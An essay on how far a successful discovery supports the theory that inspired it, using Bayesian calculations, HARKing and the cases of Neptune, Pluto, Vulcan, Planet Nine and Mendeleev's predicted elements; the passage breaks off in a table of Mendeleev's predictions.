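# When a discovery supports the theory that inspired it

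## How evidence from a discovery reaches the theory behind it

In the philosophy of science, confirmation is the support that evidence gives to a theory. In the textbook case, somebody states a theory, works out what should follow from it, and checks whether it does. Many discoveries come about more loosely. People try something because of a theory they hold, and when it works, they count the success in the theory's favour. Physicians, physicists and builders of machine-learning systems have all argued this way, sometimes rightly. But the success does not settle whether the theory is true, because a false theory can lead to a true result. Sadi Carnot, for example, reached a correct theorem about heat engines from a mistaken idea of what heat is.

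Suppose a gardener believes that the moon draws sap through plants, and concludes that seedlings will root best if planted at dusk under a full moon. The gardener used to plant at noon and lost half the seedlings, but with the new timing nearly all of them live. A neighbour who has never thought about the moon could have given much the same advice, because young plants lose less water in the cool of the evening. Does the seedlings' survival support the theory about the moon?

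How much credit a discovery gives the theory behind it depends on the kind of credit. *Historical credit* is credit for having led people to the discovery. The moon theory deserves this, because without it this gardener would still be planting at noon. *Evidential credit* is the amount by which a discovery makes a theory more likely to be true. The moon theory gets almost none, since dusk planting would have worked about as well if the moon had no effect on sap. *Heuristic credit* is the reason a discovery gives to keep using a theory as a guide to research, whether or not the theory is true. If the lunar calendar kept yielding good advice, it might be worth consulting even for someone who thought its account of sap was nonsense.

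The belief about the moon is a *framework*, a broad set of ideas that guides research and from which people draw more specific hypotheses. Planting at dusk is a *technique*, which anyone can use and test without accepting the framework behind it. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, separate frameworks from particular theories in a similar way, using the example of people who grow up small in harsh conditions. Some researchers regard small size as an adaptation to hardship, others as damage caused by it. Nobody can test either view directly, but adaptationists can draw from theirs the testable hypothesis that smaller people do better under scarcity because they need less food. The framework gains some support if the hypothesis succeeds and loses some if it fails. How much depends on how the two are connected.

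### Finding an idea and justifying it

Early writers on scientific method did not separate the route to a result from the reasons for believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton held that a proper method of finding knowledge also secured what it found. In the nineteenth century, it became more common to judge a hypothesis by comparing its consequences with observation, an approach in which its origin does not affect its merit. Hans Reichenbach introduced the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" for this distinction in 1938. According to Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, Reichenbach wanted to distinguish the way theories actually develop from their rational reconstruction, the orderly chain of reasons that someone can set out afterwards. Karl Popper separated the two more sharply,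 writing that how a new idea occurs to a person may interest psychologists but is "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge".

On this view the gardener's moon belongs wholly to discovery. Later philosophers often put a third stage between the two, called pursuit, in which people develop an idea that nobody has yet shown to be right. Heuristic credit belongs to that stage, where someone can have good reason to spend a year on an idea without having good reason to believe it.

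A theory can still gain support from a discovery it inspired. It does so when the result follows from the theory, or at least when the theory makes the result more likely, which is a stronger relation than having suggested the experiment. In 1819 Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light to a competition of the French Academy. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that the theory implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small round disk. This seemed absurd, and Poisson expected it to refute the theory, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Barnes retells the episode in *The Paradox of Predictivism* as the standard example of a glorious prediction. The spot supports Fresnel's theory because it follows from the theory, regardless of who did the calculation or what inspired the experiment.

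### The arithmetic of credit

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the gain. For a theory T and a result E it has a convenient form in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

P(T given E) / P(not-T given E) = [P(E given T) / P(E given not-T)] × [P(T) / P(not-T)]

The left-hand side is the odds on T after the result, and the last fraction is the odds before it. The fraction between them, the *likelihood ratio*, is the probability of the result if T is true divided by its probability if T is false. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds by ten, but a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, however surprising or useful the result is. For the moon theory, the ratio is barely above 1.

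Most real cases have a hypothesis in the middle, between the framework and the success. Suppose a framework F has a probability of 0.3. People working within F propose a specific hypothesis H, which has a probability of 0.5 if F is true and 0.2 if F is false. They build a technique on H. The technique works with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.1 if it is false, and the truth of F makes no further difference to whether it works. Before anyone tries it, the probabilities are:

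P(H) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29

P(success) = 0.29 × 0.9 + 0.71 × 0.1 = 0.332

The technique works. The new probability of H is the part of 0.332 that came from H being true, which is 0.261, divided by the whole:

P(H given success) = 0.261 / 0.332 ≈ 0.79

So H goes from doubtful to fairly probable. For F the calculation needs the probability of success with the framework true and with it false:

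P(success given F) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

P(success given not-F) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

The likelihood ratio for F is 0.50 / 0.26, or about 1.92. This raises the odds on F from 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, to about 0.82, which is a probability of 0.45. The same success raised the probability of H from 0.29 to 0.79, but it raised the probability of F only from 0.30 to 0.45, so F is still more likely false than true.

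Better experiments on the technique would not help F much. The likelihood ratio for H was 9, but for F it cannot exceed 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5, because H might be true without F. Even a proof of H would raise F only to about 0.52. The two numbers connecting F to H, 0.5 and 0.2, matter more, and the next table varies them while holding everything else fixed.

| Probability of H if F is true | Probability of H if F is false | Likelihood ratio for F | F after the success (from 0.30) |
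|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.92 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.46 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 7.76 | 0.77 |

In the top row, the hypothesis H was just as likely without the framework F, so F gains no support, even if everyone who worked on the technique believed in F. In the lower two rows, H follows logically from F. This supports F, but much more strongly when anyone who rejected F would have considered H unlikely.

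A framework can also gain support over many discoveries. Three independent successes like the one above would raise the probability of F from 0.30 to about 0.75. But the calculation must also include failures, and anyone who hears only about the successes will greatly overestimate the support for F. A failed technique has a likelihood ratio of 0.50 / 0.74, or about 0.68, so one success and two failures would leave the probability of F at 0.27, slightly below the initial 0.30.

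Douglas and Magnus describe an argument by Eric Barnes that is based on such track records. If scientists keep endorsing theories that later succeed, the explanation is more likely to be reliable methods than luck, and the methods are reliable because the background beliefs behind them are roughly true. Anti-realists, who doubt that success shows theories to be true about things nobody can observe, accept that the methods are reliable but don't infer that the beliefs are true. Douglas and Magnus point out that both camps still have a reason to adopt or keep the framework. A good record therefore gives the framework heuristic credit on either view, but its evidential credit depends on whether something other than truth could explain the record.

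### Auxiliary assumptions

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem wrote, "The physicist can never subject an isolated hypothesis to experimental test" (quoted in Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020, *Duhem's problem revisited*). To derive a testable result from a theory, one must add premises about the instruments, the surroundings and the things one has decided to ignore, called *auxiliary assumptions*. When the prediction fails, logic shows only that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is wrong. When it succeeds, it is similarly difficult to divide the credit between them.

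Jon Dorling, a philosopher of science at Amsterdam, used Bayes' theorem to divide credit and blame between a theory and the assumptions used to test it. The main case in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling 1982) is the Moon's slow acceleration, which astronomers had observed. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newtonian theory accounted for it, and scientists took this as a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation. The same observations now contradicted the prediction, but scientists treated this as only a small embarrassment. Dorling argued that their unequal treatment of the two results was rational, although it looks like favouritism.

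The prediction needed the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too weak to matter. Dorling gave Newtonian theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6, guesses at what an astronomer of the time might have bet. Nearly all the serious rivals to Newton had the same trouble with the Moon. Dorling assumed that the rivals that would have produced such an effect, with the auxiliary still in place, made up 2 percent of the rivals' total probability. The conflict then multiplies the odds on Newtonian theory by 100/103, lowering its probability from 0.9 to about 0.897, and the odds on the auxiliary by 1/500, lowering its probability from 0.6 to about 0.003.

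The auxiliary loses more than the theory even when it starts out as the more probable premise. Dorling roughly swapped the two starting probabilities, giving the theory 0.6 and the auxiliary 0.9, and found that the theory falls only to 0.56 while the auxiliary still drops to about 0.07. This happens because of the 2 percent, which reflects that people who gave up Newton would have had almost no better theory to turn to. Dorling contrasts this with Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Most rival theories predicted the rise that occurred, so in that case the failed prediction counts against the theory.

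With the same figures for the success that Laplace believed he had, and Dorling's allowance of 1 in 20 for matching the effect's sign and size by luck, the probability of Newtonian theory rises from 0.9 to about 0.996 and that of the auxiliary from 0.6 to about 0.96. A success therefore supports the auxiliary assumptions too, and they may gain more than the theory if the theory was already secure.

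Dorling also describes successes that count against the theory that predicted them. Suppose a subject in a test of extrasensory perception guesses a thousand cards in a row correctly. Believers predict a perfect score only under ideal psychological conditions, which they admit almost never occur. Sceptics think there is a real chance of cheating. A perfect score is therefore much more probable on the sceptics' view, so it should lower one's confidence in extrasensory perception.

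### Attached claims

Auxiliary assumptions help derive the result, but other claims can be attached to a theory without helping. Suppose that H entails the result E, and let X be any claim compatible with H. Then "H and X" also entails E. By Bayes' theorem, learning E divides the probability of any claim that entails E by the prior probability of E, so the probability of "H and X" rises in the same proportion as that of H. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction, or the tacking problem.

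Suppose H is "seedlings survive if planted at dusk", with a probability of 0.4, and X is "the moon draws sap", with an independent probability of 0.5. Suppose also that a gardener plants seedlings at dusk, and the probability that they survive is 0.5. If they survive, the probability of H doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, and that of "H and X" doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. The probability of X stays at 0.5. The gardener can correctly say that the evidence has doubled the probability of the whole lunar theory of planting, although it provides no support for the claim about the moon.

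Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, show that whether H and "H and X" get equal support depends on how one measures support. The support is equal if one divides the new probability by the old. If one subtracts the old from the new, H gains 0.4 in the example and the combination 0.2. By the likelihood ratio, which Fitelson prefers on other grounds, H scores 6 and the combination about 2.7. They prove that on the last two measures an irrelevant addition always weakens the support, provided that H does not already make the addition certain. They also prove that the combination always gets some support.

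Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, objects in *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox* (2013) that this hardly solves the real problem, and she has a point. A smaller boost for the package is still a boost, and someone who wants credit for X can cite it. The remedy is to ask whether the result raised the probability of each claim separately, instead of scoring the package. The gardener could also plant some seedlings at dusk under a new moon. If the moon claim is true, those seedlings should do worse, so the test would give X its own likelihood ratio.

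### Explanations that arrive afterwards

A *post hoc rationalization* is an explanation that someone supplies after a result and presents as if it had predicted or produced the result. *HARKing* (1998), by the social psychologist Norbert Kerr, describes the form this takes in research papers. The title stands for "hypothesizing after the results are known". An author sees the data, thinks of a hypothesis that fits, and writes the paper as though the hypothesis had come first. Kerr's survey data suggested that researchers widely practise at least some forms of HARKing and widely regard them as inappropriate. Mark Rubin, a psychologist, begins a short piece on *The Costs of HARKing* with a marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints targets around the holes.

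The clearest damage is to historical credit, since readers get a false account of what guided the work. Whether evidential credit also suffers is disputed. In *The Costs of HARKing*, Rubin (2022) argues that a result can fairly test the hypothesis it prompted. Rubin imagines a study in which some students eat an apple every day for a week and others eat none. The researcher measures various things and finds that the apple-eaters are in a better mood. The researcher then searches the literature and finds a theory that vitamin C improves mood and evidence that apples are rich in vitamin C. Together these imply that apples improve mood, and a reader can judge how plausible that was without using the new data. Kerr had considered this defence and doubted it, on the grounds that people who know a result can hardly reconstruct what they would have thought beforehand. Rubin replies that, however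 hindsight affects scientists' private feelings, they must publish reasons that others can check.

Rubin seems right that the probability of a result given a theory does not depend on when somebody worked it out. But a false date can hide how much choice the researcher had. The researcher measured several outcomes, and the literature might have contained a respectable reason for any of them to rise or fall. In that case, the literature as a whole made no outcome especially probable, and it gains no support from explaining the one that occurred. One check is to ask how the theory's supporters would have explained the result if the apples had made the students miserable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) surveys the wider question of whether a theory gains less support from accommodation, which means fitting a theory to a known result, than from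 a result nobody used in building it. Philosophers usually debate this using the example of Mendeleev's chemical elements.

### What would count as vindication

Saying that a discovery vindicates a theory is a much stronger claim than saying that it raised the theory's probability. The likelihood ratio should be large, though there is no agreed threshold. Even a large ratio may not make a theory probable. A ratio of 10 raises a probability of 0.30 to 0.81, but a probability of 0.01 to only 0.09.

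The ratio should also be large against the serious rivals, and a comparison with "the theory is false" can hide them. In the worked example, F had a likelihood ratio of 1.92 against its own falsehood. Suppose that 0.2 of the 0.7 probability of falsehood belongs to a rival framework G, on which H is exactly as likely as it is on F, and the other 0.5 belongs to views on which H has a probability of only 0.08. The earlier totals don't change. After the success, F still rises to 0.45, but G rises from 0.20 to 0.30, so the odds between F and G remain three to two. Supporters of F can truthfully report that its probability has risen, but they have gained no advantage over supporters of G. Barnes thinks it obvious that evidence counts for more when no competing theory plausibly explains it. To apply that rule, somebody has to work out what the competing theories imply, and supporters of a successful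 framework have little reason to do so.

Finally, the discovery has to support the part of the theory that people were disputing. Fresnel's bright spot in the middle of a shadow would have been very surprising on the rival account, which held that light consists of particles. Douglas and Magnus add that the wave theory also gave very precise values for the fringes of light at the edges of shadows. By any reasonable standard of the time, these results vindicated the wave theory over the particle theory. But Fresnel also took the waves to be vibrations in an ether that filled all space. The calculation of the spot needs waves that reinforce and cancel one another, and it comes out the same whatever the waves are made of. The ether was an idle part of the theory, meaning that the prediction follows without it, so the spot was not evidence for it.

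## Neptune and Pluto, two planets found near their predicted places

Astronomers have twice found a new planet close to where someone had calculated it would be. They found Neptune in 1846 and Pluto in 1930, and they counted Pluto as a planet until 2006. Both calculations applied Newton's law of gravity to small irregularities in the motion of Uranus. Neptune was causing the irregularities used to predict it, but Pluto is far too light to have disturbed Uranus noticeably, and the irregularities used to predict its position came from errors in the data.

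### The disturbance of Uranus

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. In 1821 the French astronomer Alexis Bouvard published tables of its motion, but he could not make all the observations fit, even after allowing for the pull of the other planets. Uranus then drifted from its calculated positions by about 2 arcseconds a year (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree).

Either the law of gravity was wrong, or something unknown was pulling on Uranus. According to MacTutor's *Mathematical discovery of planets*, George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, thought that Newton's inverse-square law might begin to fail over large distances. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge each kept Newton's law and gave up the auxiliary assumption that astronomers knew of all the planets.

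Astronomers had often calculated how one known planet disturbs another, but nobody had worked backwards from a disturbance to the position of an unseen planet. The pull on Uranus depends on the unseen planet's mass and its position at each date, and that position depends on the size, shape and orientation of its orbit. The orbit of Uranus was uncertain too, because astronomers had fitted it to observations already affected by the disturbance.

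Both men reduced the number of unknowns by assuming a distance for the planet. The Titius–Bode law, a rule of thumb with no theory behind it, roughly matches the distances of the planets from Mercury to Uranus. It puts the next planet at 38.8 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun. Adams began with twice the distance of Uranus, which is nearly the same. Both men then solved for the planet's mass, the orientation and eccentricity (elongation) of its orbit, and its position along that orbit, looking for the values that best removed the errors in Uranus's predicted positions. *The curious aftermath of Neptune's discovery* (Kent 2011) mentions a series expansion with 144 terms. Adams disliked the arbitrary distance and later tested others against the observations.

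Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory received Le Verrier's predicted position on 23 September 1846 and looked that night. Galle read out the stars while a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a new chart. In less than an hour d'Arrest exclaimed, "that star is not on the map!" *Legacy and Refinements* (Whitmore, 2026) reports that the object was within about a degree of the place Le Verrier had indicated.

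The rest of the prediction was much less accurate. Le Verrier predicted an average distance of 36.2 AU from the Sun and a mass of 36 Earths, but Neptune is at 30.1 AU and has a mass of 17 Earths. Adams was further off, with about 37 AU and 50 Earths. Both predicted elongated orbits, with eccentricities of 0.11 and 0.12, but Neptune's orbit is almost circular, with an eccentricity of about 0.008.

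### Peirce's "happy accident"

In Washington, Sears Cook Walker found that the French astronomer Lalande had recorded Neptune as a star in 1795. Walker used the half century of motion since then to calculate a nearly circular orbit, unlike either predicted orbit. Benjamin Peirce, a Harvard mathematician, confirmed Walker's result and told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in March 1847 that Neptune was not the planet of Le Verrier's theory and that "its discovery by Galle must be regarded as a happy accident."

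Kent describes the uproar this caused. Edward Everett, the president of Harvard, asked Peirce to suppress the announcement because such an accident was so improbable. Peirce replied that an error in the calculations was even more improbable. The German mathematician Carl Jacobi called the claim monstrous, while Adams thought it rested on an imperfect view of how planets disturb one another. Airy accepted that Peirce had shown Le Verrier's orbit to be wrong, and Carl Friedrich Gauss also respected the American work.

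Peirce was right about the orbit, but that doesn't make the discovery an accident. Uranus moves faster than Neptune and overtook it in about 1821. Until then Neptune was ahead and pulled Uranus forward, and afterwards it was behind and held Uranus back. The date of this change shows when Uranus passed the unseen planet, and therefore which direction it lay in. The date is a much weaker guide to distance, because a heavier planet farther out can have a similar effect. The elongated orbits also helped, because in those decades they brought the predicted planets closest to the Sun, at 32 or 33 AU, where they would have moved around it almost as fast as Neptune.

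Batygin, Fred Adams and colleagues point out in *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) that the most important quantity for Uranus was Neptune's mass divided by the square of its distance. They write that Le Verrier and Adams predicted this ratio much more accurately than the mass or the distance alone. That seems generous, because on the figures above Le Verrier's ratio was too large by a factor of about 1.5 and Adams's by about 1.9. Those errors are smaller than the errors in mass but larger than the errors in distance.

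The predicted orbits would not have stayed useful for long. Le Verrier's planet would take 217 years to orbit the Sun, while Neptune takes 165. Whitmore calculates that at their average speeds the two would drift about 26 degrees apart in fifty years. But Galle looked in 1846, at the end of the period Le Verrier had fitted, when the predicted direction was still good. Peirce himself accepted that the real Neptune could account for the motion of Uranus and that Le Verrier had correctly worked out where to look. The prediction succeeded because it led astronomers to the planet that was disturbing Uranus.

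### Lowell and Planet X

Percival Lowell, who had built an observatory in Arizona, wrote in 1915 that Neptune's discovery had led people to believe in further planets, a belief "begotten of that success" (quoted in Stern and Mitton, *Pluto and Charon*, 2005). This is heuristic credit, because the method's one success was a reason to try it again. After allowing for Neptune, astronomers still saw small differences between the predicted and observed motion of Uranus, and Lowell used them to calculate the orbit of a "Planet X" with 6.6 times the mass of Earth.

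Lowell searched from 1905 until his death in 1916. Some of the photographs from those years contain faint images of Pluto that nobody noticed. His observatory resumed the search in the late 1920s and hired Clyde Tombaugh, an amateur from Kansas, to photograph the sky and compare plates taken on different nights. In February 1930 Tombaugh found a point of light that had moved between plates, about 6 degrees from Lowell's predicted position.

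Newspapers and astronomers saw Pluto's discovery as a repeat of Neptune's. The Harvard Crimson's *New Planet Ninth of Solar System* reported in March 1930 that the planet's position "agreed perfectly" with the predicted longitude, and compared the method with the one used to find Neptune. But Pluto was about six times fainter than expected, and it looked like a point through the telescope, while a planet the size of Neptune should have shown a disk.

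Astronomers could not weigh Pluto directly, because they knew of no moon orbiting it. They estimated its mass from the disturbances it was supposed to cause, which assumed that Lowell was right about the cause. According to *A history of the determination of Pluto's mass* (1980), the estimates were about one Earth mass at first and about a tenth of an Earth mass in the 1970s. In 1978 astronomers discovered Pluto's moon Charon, whose orbit shows how strong Pluto's gravity is. The modern value is 0.0022 Earth masses, about 1/3,000 of Lowell's figure.

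The table shows what each predictor got right.

| | Average distance (AU) | Eccentricity | Mass (Earths) | Error in direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Verrier's planet | 36.2 | 0.11 | 36 | about 1° |
| Adams's planet | 37 | 0.12 | 50 | about 2° |
| Neptune | 30.1 | 0.008 | 17 | |
| Lowell's Planet X | 43 | 0.20 | 6.6 | about 6° |
| Pluto | 39.5 | 0.25 | 0.0022 | |

Lowell's predicted orbit is closer to Pluto's in shape and size than Le Verrier's is to Neptune's, so by that measure Lowell made the better prediction. But the resemblance must be a coincidence, because Pluto has too little mass to have produced the evidence Lowell used.

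Some astronomers concluded that the real Planet X had not yet been found. Robert Harrington of the US Naval Observatory tested about a third of a million combinations of orbit, mass and planet against the observations of Uranus and Neptune. In *The Location of Planet X*, Harrington (1988) reported that the fits to Uranus clustered in two almost opposite parts of the sky. Pluto had been "coincidently close" to the less likely region in 1930. He expected a planet of about four Earth masses in the more likely region, in Scorpius.

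Five years later, Myles Standish of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory removed the reason for the search. Data from Voyager 2's 1989 flyby had shown Neptune's mass to be 0.5 percent smaller than astronomers had thought. Croswell (1993), in *Hopes Fade in Hunt for Planet X*, reports that when Standish used the new figure, he found that Uranus had kept to its expected path for 160 years, apart from observational errors. One apparent deviation, between 1895 and 1905, came mostly from a single telescope, and two others working at the time did not show it. Harrington, who had never put the odds of Planet X at better than 50–50, replied that some of the irregularities got smaller but did not disappear.

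So Harrington's best fits had described similar planets, even though the data provided no evidence for one. This matters for judging Lowell too, because several people who fit planets to the same mistaken observations may get similar answers.

### Hits and attempts

The major planets stay close to the ecliptic, the plane of the Earth's orbit, so a single angle between 0 and 360 degrees roughly describes a predicted position. If the prediction is unrelated to the planet's actual position, the chance that the planet lies within 1 degree on either side is 2/360, or 1 in 180. The chance that it lies within 6 degrees is 12/360, or 1 in 30. Calculations from Uranus's motion tend to allow two opposite positions. Lowell's did too, although the search concentrated on the one that was easier to see from Arizona. If a planet near either position would have counted as a success, the 6-degree chance doubles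 to 1 in 15.

Suppose a sound calculation would come this close half the time. Then Neptune's position was 90 times as likely if Le Verrier was right about the planet as it was if the match was luck, and Pluto's was 7.5 times as likely if Lowell was right. In 1930, someone who knew only Pluto's position had a fair reason to be more confident in Lowell's prediction. But its faintness was already evidence against the prediction, and Pluto's mass later showed that Lowell was wrong.

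But these figures are calculated as if each prediction were the only one, and Batygin and colleagues list many others. Jacques Babinet predicted a planet beyond Neptune in 1848, David Todd did so in 1877, and Camille Flammarion later predicted another. George Forbes predicted two, and William Pickering predicted seven between 1909 and 1932, with masses from 0.045 to 20,000 Earths. Scientific American's *Is There a Trans-Neptunian Planet?* noted that Forbes and Pickering had put planets in quite different parts of the sky and that both might exist.

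With Lowell's, that makes thirteen planets. If each had come with one position and an independent 1 in 30 chance of lying within 6 degrees of Pluto, the chance of at least one hit would be:

1 − (29/30)^13 ≈ 0.36

If each attempt had given two positions, the chance would be about 0.59. This figure is rough, because the attempts were not independent and some gave vague positions or none. Still, a hit like Lowell's was not very surprising once so many people had tried. Including Le Verrier's, there were fourteen attempts, and the chance that at least one would land within a degree of a real planet by luck is still only about 0.075. It also seems harsh to count later failures against Le Verrier, since most came from people imitating his success.

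Tombaugh depended less on the predicted position than Galle did. After finding Pluto, he continued the survey for 13 years and covered much of the northern sky. A search on that scale would probably have found Pluto even if Lowell had predicted a different position. Lowell still deserves historical credit for starting the search and founding the observatory that carried it out.

### What the planets say about gravity

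The discovery of Neptune strongly supported the hypothesis that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus. It also somewhat supported Newton's law, because Airy's alternative gave no reason to expect a planet in that place. But astronomers were already much more confident in Newton's law than in the planet, so the discovery raised their confidence in the planet more. It supported the direction Le Verrier had calculated for the planet, but not the orbit. It counted against the Titius–Bode law, which had helped to start the calculation, because Neptune is almost 9 AU closer to the Sun than that law requires.

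The discovery of Pluto supported neither Lowell's hypothesis nor his calculation. It was not evidence against Newton's law either. Standish's result gave the law modest support, because the motion of Uranus fit the law once astronomers used the right mass for Neptune.

Le Verrier had meanwhile tried the same method on Mercury. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, moves forward. The pull of the known planets explains all but about 43 arcseconds per century of this movement. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that something inside Mercury's orbit caused the rest, and the proposed planet became known as Vulcan.

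A French country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, soon reported having seen Vulcan cross the Sun. *A Medical Astronomer*, a report from 1860, describes his homemade equipment, which included a pendulum made from an ivory ball and string. Le Verrier visited him and accepted the sighting, but nobody ever confirmed it. In the 1861 *Annual Address*, a speaker told the Medical Association of Georgia that the detection of Vulcan was as much a cause for wonder as that of Neptune.

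In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity, a new theory of gravity, accounts for the missing movement. The extra turn in each orbit, in radians, is:

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light, a is Mercury's average distance from the Sun and e is the eccentricity of its orbit. The formula gives about 0.104 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century.

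Einstein could not adjust any of these quantities to fit Mercury, whereas Vulcan's supporters could choose both the planet's mass and its distance from the Sun. Batygin and colleagues show that a planet of three Earth masses circling the Sun every three days would have produced the anomaly. The size of the anomaly was therefore weak evidence for Vulcan, since its supporters could have chosen a mass and distance to match a different value.

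Newton's law was accurate enough for Uranus, whose unexplained motion was due to an undiscovered planet. Mercury's was due to an error in the law, not a missing planet. Astronomers could not have known this in advance, and after Neptune it was reasonable to look for another planet. The Mercury case also limits how far Neptune's discovery supports Newton's law. Einstein's theory gives almost exactly the same motion for Uranus as Newton's does, so an astronomer who started from general relativity would have predicted Neptune in the same place. Neptune's discovery therefore supports Newton's law against Airy's suggestion, but not against Einstein's theory.

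### The search for Planet Nine

Konstantin Batygin and Michael Brown of the California Institute of Technology proposed another unseen planet in 2016. Some icy bodies far beyond Neptune have very elongated orbits that seem to point in roughly the same direction, and a distant planet could keep them aligned. By 2019, Batygin and colleagues estimated that this planet, called Planet Nine, has a mass of 5 to 10 Earths and an average distance of 400 to 800 AU from the Sun. *Astronomers uncover new evidence in the hunt for a missing planet* (Cooper, 2026) reported that nobody had found it as of the end of November 2026.

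The clustering itself is in doubt. Astronomers can see these bodies only when they are fairly close to the Sun, and only in parts of the sky where someone has looked, so patchy searching could make the orbits seem to line up. Siraj, Chyba and Tremaine (2026), in *Measuring Apsidal Clustering*, avoid much of this problem. If astronomers know a body's position, its orbital plane, and the size and shape of its orbit, the orbit can point in only two directions, depending on whether the body is moving towards or away from the Sun. A telescope should be about equally likely to find the body in either case, so comparing the two directions for each body cancels out the unevenness of the search.

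The clustering among 25 bodies was 1.9 sigma, where sigma measures how far a pattern departs from what chance would produce. It was 2.7 sigma in the earlier sample of 21, and two recently discovered bodies account for most of the drop. The direction of the clustering is uncertain over about half the sky, and Siraj and colleagues conclude that the maps people have used to search for the planet are too narrow.

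Tracking of the Cassini spacecraft around Saturn had seemed to allow for a distant planet's pull, but *Can the gravitational effect of Planet X be detected in current-era tracking* (2022) notes that including the mass of the known belt of icy bodies beyond Neptune reduces the discrepancies. Standish found much the same with the original Planet X when he corrected the mass of Neptune.

Two other papers add to the number of predictions. Galiazzo and Finch (2026), in *The Mass, Orbit and Location of Planet Nine Derived from Classical Astrophysics*, put the planet in Taurus. Lykawka, Bernardinelli and Horner (2026), in *Signatures of an Earth-class Planet in the Distant Solar System*, argue for a smaller "Planet X2", with about two Earth masses and an average distance of 350 to 500 AU. Their case rests on simulations of 4.5 billion years of the solar system's history, not on clustering. In the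 simulations, such a planet could produce several groups of distant bodies that are hard to explain with the known planets alone. However, the simulations predict fewer detections on the larger orbits than a real survey made, and a star passing close to the young Sun might have produced some of the same groups.

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile began a ten-year survey of the sky in June 2026 (Whitt, 2026, *Rubin Observatory begins 10-year timelapse of the universe*). The survey may find a planet directly, and it should also find enough distant bodies to show whether the clustering is real. It has already found a candidate dwarf planet, 2026 ED138, but another small body beyond Neptune is evidence for Planet Nine only if its orbit adds to the clustering.

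Even the discovery of a body as large as the Earth might not support Batygin and Brown's proposal much. Alan Stern, who leads NASA's New Horizons mission to Pluto, expects the far solar system to contain several bodies the size of Mars or the Earth whether or not Planet Nine exists. He bases this on simulations in which the giant planets threw many objects outwards billions of years ago, according to Cosmic Log's *Scientists lay out a new scenario for seeking out Planet X* (2026). A planet of two Earth masses on the orbit that Lykawka and colleagues describe would be much better evidence for their proposal than for Planet Nine.

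Finding a planet in the favoured half of the sky would also be weak evidence for the theory. Chance alone would put it there half the time, so even if the theory guaranteed that location, the discovery could at most double the odds that the theory is right. A planet of 5 to 10 Earth masses would be far stronger evidence if simulations using its measured orbit reproduced the observed alignment of the distant bodies. If the clustering disappears in Rubin's larger sample and somebody later finds a large planet, Batygin and Brown, much like Lowell, will have predicted a planet from evidence that did not hold up.

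## Mendeleev's elements and whether prediction counts for more

Like Le Verrier, the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev described something nobody had yet seen. In 1869 he arranged the known elements by atomic weight, the mass of their atoms on a scale where hydrogen is about 1. He found that similar chemical properties recurred at intervals, a pattern he called the periodic law, and he predicted new elements to fill the gaps in it. Chemists found three of them between 1875 and 1886.

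Mendeleev's table also included 62 elements that chemists already knew. Many philosophers think that accommodating known facts supports a theory less than predicting new ones. If so, three predictions might have supported the periodic law more than all 62 known elements did.

### Gaps in the table

The rows of the table run in order of atomic weight, and each column contains elements that behave alike. The next known element after zinc (atomic weight 65) was arsenic (75). In the next place, arsenic would have been in the same column as aluminium, but it resembles phosphorus, two columns further on. Mendeleev therefore put arsenic with phosphorus and left places empty below aluminium and silicon, and another between calcium and titanium. In 1871 he named the missing elements eka-aluminium, eka-silicon and eka-boron, using the Sanskrit word "eka", meaning "one".

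To estimate the properties of a missing element, Mendeleev averaged those of the four elements around it. He demonstrated this on selenium, which chemists had already weighed. Its neighbours are sulphur (32) and tellurium (127.5) above and below, and arsenic (75) and bromine (80) on either side:

(32 + 127.5 + 75 + 80) / 4 ≈ 78.6

The accepted value was 79. However, Scerri and Worrall (2001) point out in *Prediction and the Periodic Table* that Mendeleev did not always use this method. For eka-aluminium the average is 70.9, but he published a lower figure and never explained why.

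| Element and year found | Property | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium (eka-aluminium), 1875 | Atomic weight | 68 | about 69 |
| | Density (g/cm³) | about 6 | 4.7, corrected to 5.9 |
| | Melting point | between 155 and 660 °C | 30 °C |
| Scandium (eka-boron), 1879 | Atomic weight | 45 | 44.6 |
| Germanium (eka-silicon), 1886 | Atomic weight | 70, revised to 72 | 72 |
| | Melting point | very high | about 950 °C |

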